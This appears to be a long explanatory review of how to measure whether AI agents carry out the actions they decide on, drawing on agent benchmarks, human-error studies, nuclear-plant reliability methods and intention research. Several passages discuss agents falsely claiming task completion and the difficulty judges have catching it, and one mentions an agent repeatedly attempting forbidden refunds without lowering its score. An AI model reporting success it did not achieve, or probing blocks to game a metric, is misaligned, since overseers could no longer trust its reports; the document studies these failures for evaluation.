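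The action executability rate is the share of actions whose preconditions hold when the agent issues them. An agent can open a drawer, for instance, only if the drawer is closed and within reach. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) measured this rate in simulated household and tabletop tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 93.6% on the tabletop tasks but completed only 23.1% of them. An action counts as executable if its preconditions hold, even if it is pointless, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's actions (47.7%) needlessly repeated something it had already tried.

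The executability rate partly measures decision quality. An agent that tries to open a drawer it has already opened has forgotten that the drawer is open, and executing its choice perfectly wouldn't help. The rate also misses some execution failures, such as a drawer that jams even though every precondition for opening it is met.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) defines the other three metrics, which compare an agent's actions with a plan. Plan quality is how well the plan suits the goal and the environment. Plan adherence is how fully the executed actions complete the plan's steps. Plan-order faithfulness is whether the agent carries out the steps in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between.

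Suppose the refund agent declares four steps: look up the order, check eligibility, send the refund, email the customer. If it emails the customer before sending the refund, its adherence is 100% but it fails on step order. If it skips the eligibility check, its adherence is 75%. If it completes all four steps in order but also sends a second refund, it passes on both adherence and step order, because neither metric penalises extra actions. If it follows a plan to refund the wrong customer, only plan quality is low.

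The plan metrics start from a record of the decision, so they can catch actions that the agent never issued. But a plan step such as "send the refund" may not specify the amount, in which case a 600-euro refund completes it even if the agent had decided on a different amount. An agent that drops a step because it can't carry it out can also still follow the revised plan perfectly. An evaluator should therefore keep the earlier versions of the plan and note the reason for each change.

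Plan quality is the measure furthest from execution, and it may not predict success. In one set of household tasks, Oota and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.181 between a language model's rating of a plan and whether the agent completed the task.

### One log, several rates

Consider an invented log in which an agent decides to act 1,000 times. It never issues 60 of the actions, it writes 40 in a form that the receiving software can't read, and checks block another 50. That leaves 850 submitted actions, of which 848 execute and 840 have the intended effect. All of the following rates are correct:

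| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executed, out of submitted | 848 / 850 | 99.8% |
| Intended effect, out of submitted | 840 / 850 | 98.8% |
| Executed, out of all calls written | 848 / 940 | 90.2% |
| Intended effect, out of decisions not blocked | 840 / 950 | 88.4% |
| Executed, out of decisions | 848 / 1,000 | 84.8% |
| Intended effect, out of decisions | 840 / 1,000 | 84.0% |

The first rate is useful to the engineer who maintains the refund service, since it shows that the service nearly always works when it receives a proper request. The last rate is more useful to a customer waiting for a refund. An action execution success rate could be 99.8% or 90.2%, depending on whether malformed and blocked calls count as issued.

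Enactment reliability is the number of actions carried out divided by all 1,000 decisions. Eight actions executed without the intended effect, and whether they count as carried out depends on the reason. If the software returned a success code but did nothing, they were not carried out and the rate is 84.0%. If the bank sent the money back, they were carried out and the rate is 84.8%. The log doesn't show which happened, so finding out requires checking the payment processor's records.

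Some checks will be inconclusive. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot-controlling agents, requires each agent to state whether it succeeded, and counts attempts that ended without a statement separately from those with a wrong one. Evaluators can likewise count unknown effects separately. If 20 of the 840 successes above had been unknown instead, the result would be a range from 82% to 84%.

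### Blocked actions

The 50 blocked actions are harder to classify. If 45 were refunds that the company's written rules forbid and five were legitimate refunds that the check stopped by mistake, those five are enactment failures because the agent chose a permitted action and the system didn't carry it out.

The 45 blocked refunds are bad decisions if the agent could have known the rule. An evaluator should count them separately, as blocks by a working safeguard, which makes the main rate 840 out of 955, or 88.0%. An agent could then attempt forbidden refunds repeatedly without lowering its score, so the evaluator should also report, next to the rate, how many actions were rightly blocked and how many forbidden refunds got through.

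A tool call can be blocked even when the action itself is allowed. *ToolGate* (2026) checks conditions before and after each tool call. The calls it rejects include those with invented parameters and those that skip a required earlier step, such as getting permission to edit a file. An invented parameter is an enactment failure if the agent had already settled on the right value. Rejecting the call prevents harm but doesn't carry out the chosen action.

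An agent may also stop itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a system behaves reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a person. That seems right for the system as a whole, but for enactment reliability, how to count the stop depends on when it happens. If the agent hasn't yet decided to issue a refund, for example, there is no refund decision to enact, and asking a person is itself the chosen action. If it had decided to issue the refund and then reconsidered, the evaluator should record a changed decision instead of an omission.

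### How many trials a claim needs

A rate from 1,000 decisions is an estimate, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different one. If trials are independent and share the same chance of success p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. For n trials, an approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 - p) / n)

For 840 successes in 1,000 trials, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% plus or minus about 2.3 points (roughly 82% to 86%). The approximation breaks down near 100%. For 848 successes in 850 trials, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The exact binomial method gives about 99.15% to 99.97%, so an observed success rate of 99.8% is compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.85%.

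A test with no failures at all is the simplest case. As with the steps of a long task, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. To claim a reliability of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough trials that an agent with a reliability of only 99.9% would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

This is called the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. A claim of 99% reliability requires about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of 99.99% requires about 30,000. Showing that step accuracy exceeds the 0.9936 needed for the 100-step plan requires about 470.

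An agent with a true reliability of 99.9% will fail this test 95% of the time, and one with 99.99% will still fail it about 26% of the time. Evaluators can allow one failure if they decide to in advance, but they then need about 4,740 trials. If they instead add trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Clustered failures and changing systems

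The rule of three assumes independent trials, and execution failures often violate this assumption. For example, the Windows launch altered every command of 8,000 characters or more, so three thousand successes with short commands provide no evidence about long ones.

Suppose an evaluator records 3,000 actions without a failure, from 100 sessions of 30 actions each. If failures are independent, this supports a claim of 99.9% reliability. If each session either fails entirely or not at all, the evaluator has only 100 independent trials, which support a claim of 97%. The supportable figure is probably somewhere in between, but the evaluator can't tell where without failures to check for clustering. Similarly, repeating one task many times suits consistency scores such as pass^k but reveals little about other tasks.

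Pan and colleagues show how much clustering can matter, using records of self-driving cars on public roads in California. They studied how often the cars left autonomous mode per mile driven. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if the events were independent. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, which made the apparent improvement indistinguishable from no change.

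They also warn that a count of failures can't be converted to a rate unless someone records the exposure, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls. The car companies would have ranked differently by total events than by events per mile.

Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid once a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, and that developers should retest whatever the change affects. Frequent changes can make claims of high reliability difficult to support. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and its harness changes every week, each version accumulates at most 700 trials. Even with no failures, 700 trials support a claim of only about 99.6%. Pooling trials from several versions gives a larger sample but assumes that the updates did not affect execution.

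Testers can find failures faster by concentrating on difficult conditions, such as long commands or faulty tools. The failure rate they measure applies to those conditions, so to convert it into a rate for ordinary use, they need to know how often those conditions normally occur.

### Judges that label traces

All of these calculations assume that each action is labelled correctly. When evaluators can't check the state directly, they often ask a language model to read the agent's trace (the log of its messages, tool calls and results) and label the errors.

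Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used separate judges for plan quality, plan adherence, tool calling and other qualities. Together these judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in a test set, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 154. However, a judge can find most errors and still overcount them. The published precision and recall imply that the plan-adherence judge found about 58 of the 65 plan-adherence errors but also raised about 53 other flags, so its total of 111 would overstate the number of errors by about 70%. The true overstatement is probably smaller, because Jia and colleagues point out that the human labels were incomplete and that some of the extra flags were real errors.

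They also ran each judge five times on the same traces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, agreement between runs was 0.83 for the plan-adherence judge and 0.63 for the plan-quality judge. These scores are reassuring about random variation but not about bias, since a judge can make the same mistake in every run.

People disagree about these labels too. Oota and colleagues had two annotators decide whether each of 100 traces preserved the declared plan. The annotators' agreement was only 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. An automatic rule-based checker agreed with them at 0.31 and 0.34, about as well as they agreed with each other, but the human labels are too inconsistent to show that any of the three is right. Labeling the wording of a message is easier. When Advani checked whether 200 closing messages claimed success or admitted failure,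 the human and automatic labels agreed at 0.86.

False completions seem especially hard for judges. Advani tested five models with five prompts on the customer-service traces, and in one variant gave them the full task specification. The score was the chance that a judge ranks a random false completion as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65. Confident wording made the judges more likely to accept a closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but it learned from examples correctly labelled by the state check, so it can't replace that check.

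Judges did better in other studies. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge generally noticed when an agent's tool calls didn't support its claim of success. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Better evidence could explain the difference, although Advani's judges still did poorly when the agent's words were removed and the tool outputs were left in. The results are also not directly comparable, because a judge can catch most false claims by doubting every claim.

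False alarms become the main problem when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions fail, and a judge catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the successes. It will flag about 59 actions, and the agent's reliability will appear to be 94.1% instead of 99%. People can recheck the 59 and remove the false alarms. Finding the tenth failure takes much more work, because it is among the 941 actions the judge passed.

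## Studies of people: slips, operator error and unkept intentions

Since the 1890s, psychologists have collected cases of people saying or doing something they didn't mean to. The early collections were mostly of speech errors. Norman (1981) studied actions in *Categorization of Action Slips*, using about 1,000 incidents from his own notes, other researchers' collections and official accident reports. One person meant to throw a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, which was in a different room. Another poured orange juice into a coffee cup instead of the glass beside it.

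Norman calls these errors slips, meaning that the person chose a sensible action but did something else. A mistake is a faulty plan carried out well. Dalhousie University's *Classification of errors (Norman, 1981)* gives an example of a mistake in which a computer user tries to close a window by dragging it to the trash can. The user moves the mouse as planned but is wrong about what the trash can does.

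James Reason, a psychologist whose examples Norman used, made the same distinction between planning and execution. He also distinguished slips from lapses, in which a person forgets what to do, such as forgetting to post a letter. Medical Algorithms' *Classification of Ferner and Aronson for Human Error* applies these terms to medication errors and treats both as failures to execute a suitable plan. As enactment failures, lapses are usually omissions and slips are usually substitutions.

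Norman explains slips with schemas, which are stored routines for skilled actions. An intention activates a main routine, which activates smaller ones, and each of these runs when the circumstances seem to match. His example is a driver who means to go to the fish store. The route is almost the same as his route home, so he needs a special routine to take over at one turn. If that routine isn't active enough when he gets there, the habitual one continues and he drives home instead.

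In some of Norman's cases, thinking of an action takes the place of doing it. One person thought of asking someone to make more coffee, never asked, and later complained that there wasn't any. Several students who wanted to stop a program typed a percent sign, which their computer displayed after a program stopped, instead of pressing the key that would stop it. An agent that writes "your refund is on its way" without sending the refund appears to make the same error, though the cause may be different.

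Norman's slips also include some errors that are not enactment failures. In one experimental text editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript. A typist who did this pressed the keys they had decided to press, but their decision rested on a false belief about which mode the editor was in.

A collection of slips can't show how often people slip, because nobody counted the actions that went right. It also over-represents the slips that people notice. Norman argues that a person can detect a slip only by comparing what happened with what they intended. Omissions are harder to detect because someone who has forgotten both the action and the intention has nothing to compare the outcome with.

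Researchers can measure how often people carry out an intended action in laboratory experiments because they know what each participant was supposed to do. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe an experiment by Einstein and colleagues in which young, healthy adults had to wait five seconds before carrying out an intended action. 8% forgot, and 24% did when the researchers divided their attention, so enactment reliability fell from 92% to 76% for the same intended action. Memory Key's *Action slips* similarly reports that a three-second interruption doubled the rate of sequence errors in tasks with a fixed order of steps.

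### Error rates for plant operators

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants need error rates for operators as well as failure rates for pumps and valves. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, provided an early and influential method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst divides a task into steps, estimates the probability of an error at each, and combines the estimates. The final version from Sandia National Laboratories is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, written procedures and plant practices that make errors likely.

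Some specialists object to dividing tasks this way. They argue that people pursue goals, and that someone with the right intention will rarely leave out a routine step, because they keep comparing their results with what they expect. On this view, analysts should concentrate on whether operators understand the situation. The objection is persuasive where a missing step soon becomes obvious, as when a pump fails to start, but much less so where nothing visible changes, as Norman's point about forgotten intentions suggests.

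A later method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), keeps the two kinds of failure separate. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* divides the probability of human error into failures of diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and failures of action (carrying out a known procedure). *SPAR-H*, a reference page on the method, gives a base error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The action rate corresponds to an enactment reliability of 99.9% under ordinary conditions.

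The analyst then multiplies each base rate by eight factors, including available time, stress, complexity and experience. According to Boring and Blackman, the multipliers typically represent normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some factors also have multipliers for better-than-normal performance.

Suppose a crew has to identify which of several pipes is leaking and then close the right valve. Stress is high and there is barely enough time. Taking 2 as an illustrative multiplier for the stress and 10 for the lack of time, the calculation is:

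diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

action: 0.001 × 2 × 10 = 0.02

The crew succeeds only if it gets both the diagnosis and the action right, so its chance of failure is 1 - (0.8 × 0.98), or about 22%. Under ordinary conditions it would be about 1.1%. If the valve also has a misleading label that makes errors in closing it ten times as likely, the chance of a diagnosis error stays at 0.2, the chance of an action error rises from 0.02 to 0.2, and the chance of failure becomes 36%. A new label would bring it back to 22%, while better training in finding leaks would not reduce errors in closing the valve. A combined error rate would not show whether to change the label or the training.

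Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are separate. If the crew is stressed only because it is short of time, multiplying by both counts the same problem twice. The product can also exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. In the example, a further multiplier of 50 would raise the diagnosis failure rate from 0.2 to 10. Applying the multipliers to the odds of failure instead of the probability keeps the result below 1, at about 0.91.

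Errors can also affect one another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s step-by-step guide to SPAR-H includes a separate step for dependence between errors. An operator might misread a gauge once in 100 times, and a colleague who checks the reading might have the same error rate. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. If the gauge is confusing and misleads them both, this could happen as often as once in 100 times.

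### Checking the predictions

Researchers can test such predictions by putting crews in a control-room simulator, but this works much better for large error rates than for small ones. Suppose 20 crews face the leaking pipe, without the misleading label, and the predicted failure rate is 22%. About four should fail. If four do, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 44%, so the result fits the prediction but would also fit a prediction of 10%.

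The base rate for actions is far harder to check. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 crews will make an action error, and if it is ten times higher, the chance is still 82%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent runs without an error. A simulator can more realistically test whether analysts rank tasks correctly by difficulty, or whether they foresee how crews go wrong.

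Other kinds of evaluation provide less evidence about accuracy. NRC compared several methods of human reliability analysis with its own list of good practices, which can show whether a method is thorough but not whether its probabilities are right. A structured panel estimated the error probabilities for IDHEAS, a newer method designed for plants operating at power. NRC says one aim of IDHEAS is to reduce differences between analysts. Such differences can easily matter, since an analyst in the leaking-pipe example who rated the stress as normal instead of high would halve both error rates.

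SPAR-H's 99.9% is therefore better read as a planning assumption than as a measurement of how reliably operators act. The method's separation of diagnosis from action seems sounder than its particular numbers, and later methods have divided the process further. According to NRC, the version of IDHEAS for assessing particular events separately models detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. SPAR-H's "diagnosis" combines the first three, so a high diagnosis error rate could mean that operators misunderstood the plant or that they understood it and chose badly.

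### Intentions that people don't keep

Operators usually act within minutes of deciding. Psychologists who study health and other everyday behaviour look at much longer delays, such as the time between deciding to exercise and going to the gym. A typical study asks people how strongly they intend to do something and later measures whether they did it.

In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses of studies relating people's intentions to their behaviour. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) reports that they covered 422 studies and 82,107 people, and that intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour (the square of the average correlation, 0.53). That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but the 28% isn't the share of intentions that people carry out.

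Two groups can have the same correlation between intention and behaviour but very different enactment reliability. Suppose half of each group intends to exercise. In the first group, 44% of the intenders exercise and nobody else does, so the correlation is 0.53 and enactment reliability is 44%. In the second, all of the intenders exercise and so do 56% of the others. The correlation is again 0.53, but enactment reliability is 100%. The correlation is the same because it also reflects what people do when they don't intend to exercise.

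Sheeran divided people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Sheeran and Webb report that most of the gap between intention and action came from people who intended to act and didn't, whom they call inclined abstainers. Only about half of the people who intend to be physically active follow through.

That figure of one half is the closest of these results to an enactment rate, but it probably understates how reliably people carry out a settled choice, because some people change their minds between the questionnaire and the measurement. Sheeran and Webb find that the stability of an intention over time is the best indicator of whether someone will act on it, and they describe people having second thoughts at the moment of acting. Someone who decides on Monday to run on Friday, and on Friday decides to rest, has carried out the later decision. To separate a changed decision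 from an unkept one, researchers would have to ask about the intention again just before the person was due to act.

Other failures happen while people still hold the intention. They forget, miss a brief opportunity, or neglect a necessary earlier step. They can also start well and then lose track. Sheeran and Webb cite evidence that monitoring progress, for instance with a diary, makes people more likely to achieve what they intended. Yet few people regularly check their bank balances or household energy use, apparently because they would rather not know.

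Correlations don't show whether strengthening an intention would change what people do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) addressed this with a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intentions produced a smaller change in behaviour, with an effect size (d) of 0.36, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores are normally distributed, a random person from the treated group would outscore a random person from the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

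### If-then plans

An implementation intention is a plan that specifies when to act, in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". *Planning Promotes Goal Striving* (Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2011) contrasts it with a goal intention, which names only what the person wants to achieve or do. For example, someone with the goal intention "I will exercise more" might form the implementation intention "If I finish lunch on a workday, I will put on my walking shoes and go outside". Such plans are thought to work by making the situation easier to notice and tying the response to it, so that the person can start without deliberating again.

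The first large meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), found an average effect of 0.65 across 94 tests. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were already highly motivated.

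The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the lowest of those averages for behaviour, at 0.27, compared with 0.36 for all outcomes together. It also reports two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. One lowered the overall average only to 0.35, but the other lowered it to 0.15. At 0.15, a random person with a plan would outscore a random person without one only about 54% of the time. The benefit seems real, but the estimate of its size depends heavily on how many unsuccessful tests went unpublished.

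Two field studies used official or medical records, so their results don't depend on what participants said they had done. In a small trial by Sheeran and Orbell, 114 women at an English medical practice returned a questionnaire about cervical screening, and some also wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Within three months, 92% of the planning group and 69% of the control group had attended. Both groups were already highly motivated. If nearly all the women intended to go, planning cut the share of unkept intentions from 31% to 8%.

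The other study was far larger and found a much smaller difference. Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats before a 2008 primary election in Pennsylvania. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, at what time, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those assigned no call. The callers failed to reach most of the people on their list, and the estimated effect on those they did reach was 4.1 percentage points. Some of that effect could come from being reminded of the election, since the comparison group received no call.

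Trials of planning in health seldom have such records, and relatively few registered randomised trials measure behaviour objectively. Self-reports can show an effect where there is none. Suppose 60% of each group in a trial exercises. If a tenth of the non-exercisers in the control group claim to have exercised, and three tenths of those in the planning group do, perhaps because they feel more committed after writing a plan, the reported rates will be 64% and 72%. Planning will seem to have raised exercise by eight percentage points without changing anyone's behaviour. Researchers who study people therefore need to check results independently, as evaluators of software agents do.

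### Applying these results to machines

SPAR-H's separation of diagnosis and action also suits machines, because a fault can affect one without the other. A misleading valve label doesn't affect how well operators find a leak, and the Windows launch that mangled quotation marks didn't affect how well a model chose a command. An evaluator who measures the rates for diagnosis and action separately, under each set of operating conditions, can tell whether to improve the model or the software that delivers its commands. Researchers can use the same approach to study the knowing-doing gap in language models, where a model reaches a correct conclusion but fails to act on it.

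The multipliers are less suitable because they assume that a bad condition makes failure some number of times more likely, whereas software faults often occur every time a condition is met and never otherwise. A multiplier estimated from short commands, for example, would not have predicted that the Windows launch alters all very long ones. There is also no reason to expect a base rate for trained operators to apply to a language model, so machine rates have to come from tests of the machine. These tests are cheaper to repeat thousands of times than simulator sessions with licensed crews.

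People fail to act because they get tired, forget, or find something more tempting to do. A program can fail in similar ways for other reasons. Sinha and colleagues found that models become less accurate over long tasks. This looks like fatigue, but earlier errors contribute to it, so the remedy might be removing those errors from the model's history instead of rest. An if-then plan helps a person notice the moment to act. For an agent, an engineer can program the harness to send a refund as soon as the agent records its decision. The model then couldn't omit the call, although the call could still fail on arrival.

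A second agent's check may also be less useful than a second person's. Two operators have different habits and rarely lose concentration at the same moment, but two copies of a program share every fault in their code. If one copy sends its commands through a launcher that alters them, the other will too. An evaluator who multiplied their failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would make the same error as an analyst who ignored the confusing gauge.

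## Experiments that fix the plan and test only its execution

A refund of 600 euros instead of 60 is an execution error only if the agent had settled on 60. Researchers testing language models can ensure this by supplying the plan. If the instructions are to look up order 4471, refund 60 euros and email the customer, the agent doesn't have to choose the amount, so any other refund is an execution error. Researchers can also have the agent write down its own plan, then compare the plan with what the agent does. This is closer to how people use agents, but the plan may be bad, and the agent may then be right to abandon it.

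### A running total

Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in about the simplest way possible. They were responding to a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, which took failures on long puzzles as evidence that models only appear to reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the right procedure for many steps before going wrong, so the models may have known what to do and made a mistake while doing it.

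In one experiment, models receive a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is -31, the right replies are 88 and then 57. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, so mistakes should come only from execution.

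Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in 100 runs each. All but the two smallest nearly always got the first total right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. This implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, so accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to accuracy on later steps. At a constant 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

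They then tested the parts of the task separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. When the models were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models therefore seem to have difficulty keeping track of the total while doing something else. Larger models stayed accurate for longer in both families, although most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on the first step.

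### Errors that lead to more errors

The models' per-turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. This could happen because a long history is harder to use, or because a model that sees its own mistakes makes more of them. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

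When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in the history. Length can't explain this second decline, because the histories were equally long. Errors carried forward in the total can't explain it either, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total.

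Larger models showed the same effect. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 models often failed to recheck correctly and sometimes made new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. This task is unusually well suited to a short history because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A refund agent that saw only its most recent turns might forget that it had already sent the refund.

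### Reasoning before answering

In these tests the models had to reply with the total immediately. Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained these models to get tasks right rather than to continue a text. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they reasoned afresh at each turn.

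Telling the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from getting worse as the planted errors increased. This result is less certain because the researchers had to plant artificial reasoning along with the artificial answers, and the models may have reacted to the reasoning too.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much work a model could do in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave several words at once and asked for an immediate answer, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words and still got the total right at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If slips are independent, these figures imply about one slip in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers ran only 20 to 50 samples per model, so Claude 4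 Sonnet's lead over Grok 4 could easily be due to chance. All four models date from 2025, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

In theory, a model could add many numbers in parallel instead of one by one. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found the same pattern. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. The researchers also took a majority vote among several immediate answers from one model, using about as much text as reasoning would have needed, but this helped much less than reasoning did.

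### Sums and office work

An obvious objection is that an office agent would do its sums in a spreadsheet. Sinha and colleagues agree that tools can take over such steps, but reply that much reasoning is too fuzzy to turn into a program and that calling the right tools also requires reliable execution. They describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in the real world. It is clearly not sufficient, because real tasks offer many more possible actions and ways to fail. But calling it necessary seems too strong, since an agent with a good spreadsheet could be reliable at office work and still be bad at mental arithmetic.

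Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 33% in WebShop, an online shopping test, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. This is much weaker evidence than the planted errors provide, because they couldn't tell from the notes whether an agent repeated a mistake after seeing the first one or whether one misunderstanding caused both. They note that the correctness of a single step is often subjective in such tasks, which is why they built an artificial one.

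The running-total task also has only one correct plan and gives no credit for correcting a mistake. In most office work, an agent can reach the goal in several ways and correct some errors along the way.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues studied agents that choose their own plans. They used three models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks called Mind2Web and WebArena, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Each model worked under three conditions:

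- With no plan, the agent thinks, acts and reads the result in a loop.
- With a plan as text, the model first writes a plan, which the same loop then receives as part of its prompt.
- With an enforced plan, the model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a separate program for that kind controls the order of work.

To see whether agents followed their plans when nothing enforced them, Oota and colleagues wrote rules that match each step of the plan to the agent's actions. A run passes if every step the rules can score has a match, in the declared order. Extra actions are allowed. One plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to one countertop, found the mug on a second, and did the rest as planned. The rules check only which actions the agent issued, not whether they worked, so a run can pass even if the mug never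 got clean.

According to the paper's abstract, 22–45% of runs followed the plan on three of the benchmarks. The full results range more widely, from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. Agents followed longer plans less often. The table gives the percentage of runs that followed the plan, including the lowest and highest figures among the three models.

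| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

Success rates inevitably fall somewhat as plans get longer, because a single missing step fails the whole run. An agent that follows each step 80% of the time will complete 33–41% of plans with four or five steps and 21–26% of plans with six or seven. DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld, 36.7% and 21.4%, fit this well, so each step could have been just as easy to follow in its longer plans as in its shorter ones. Gemma-4-26B fell far more steeply, from 49.6% to 4.8%.

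The kind of plan may explain part of that fall. Gemma's plans on ALFWorld were either sequential, averaging 4.3 steps, or hierarchical, averaging 10 steps and dividing goals into subgoals. It followed 49.4% of the sequential plans and 0.8% of the hierarchical ones. Because the longer plans also had a different structure and probably belonged to harder tasks, the study can't show how much of the difference was due to length alone.

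The percentages are also rough, because the rules agreed only weakly with human annotators.

### Programs that enforce the plan

Enforcement seems to help a great deal. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of tasks with its plan as text and 92% with the best enforcing program. On SWE-bench Verified, it completed 36% and 44%. Oota and colleagues also found a larger advantage on longer tasks. However, they picked the best program for each benchmark after trying all four. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the kind of plan itself, it completed 72% of the ALFWorld tasks and about 42% of the SWE-bench tasks. On WebArena, it did slightly worse than with a plan as text (46% compared with 47%).

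The 92% comes from a program called Search, which writes roughly three competing plans for each task, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the most promising attempt. Oota and colleagues checked whether the extra attempts alone could explain the gain. They ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same kind of judge pick one attempt, which gave 53%. Even counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded gave only 60%. The competing plans therefore seem to help. But the method needs a fresh start for each attempt, which is easy to arrange in a simulated kitchen, so it can't be used once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending a refund.

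The program that fixes every step in advance and never revises them comes closest to testing whether an agent carries out a plan as chosen. For DeepSeek-V4, it raised success from 48% to 56% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 37% on SWE-bench Verified, but lowered it from 47% to 37% on WebArena. The hierarchical program, which divides the task among workers, reached 84% on ALFWorld without trying competing plans. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better ways of organising the work, and little from sticking to the original steps. The fixed program still isn't a pure test of execution, because the model writes a new plan for it.

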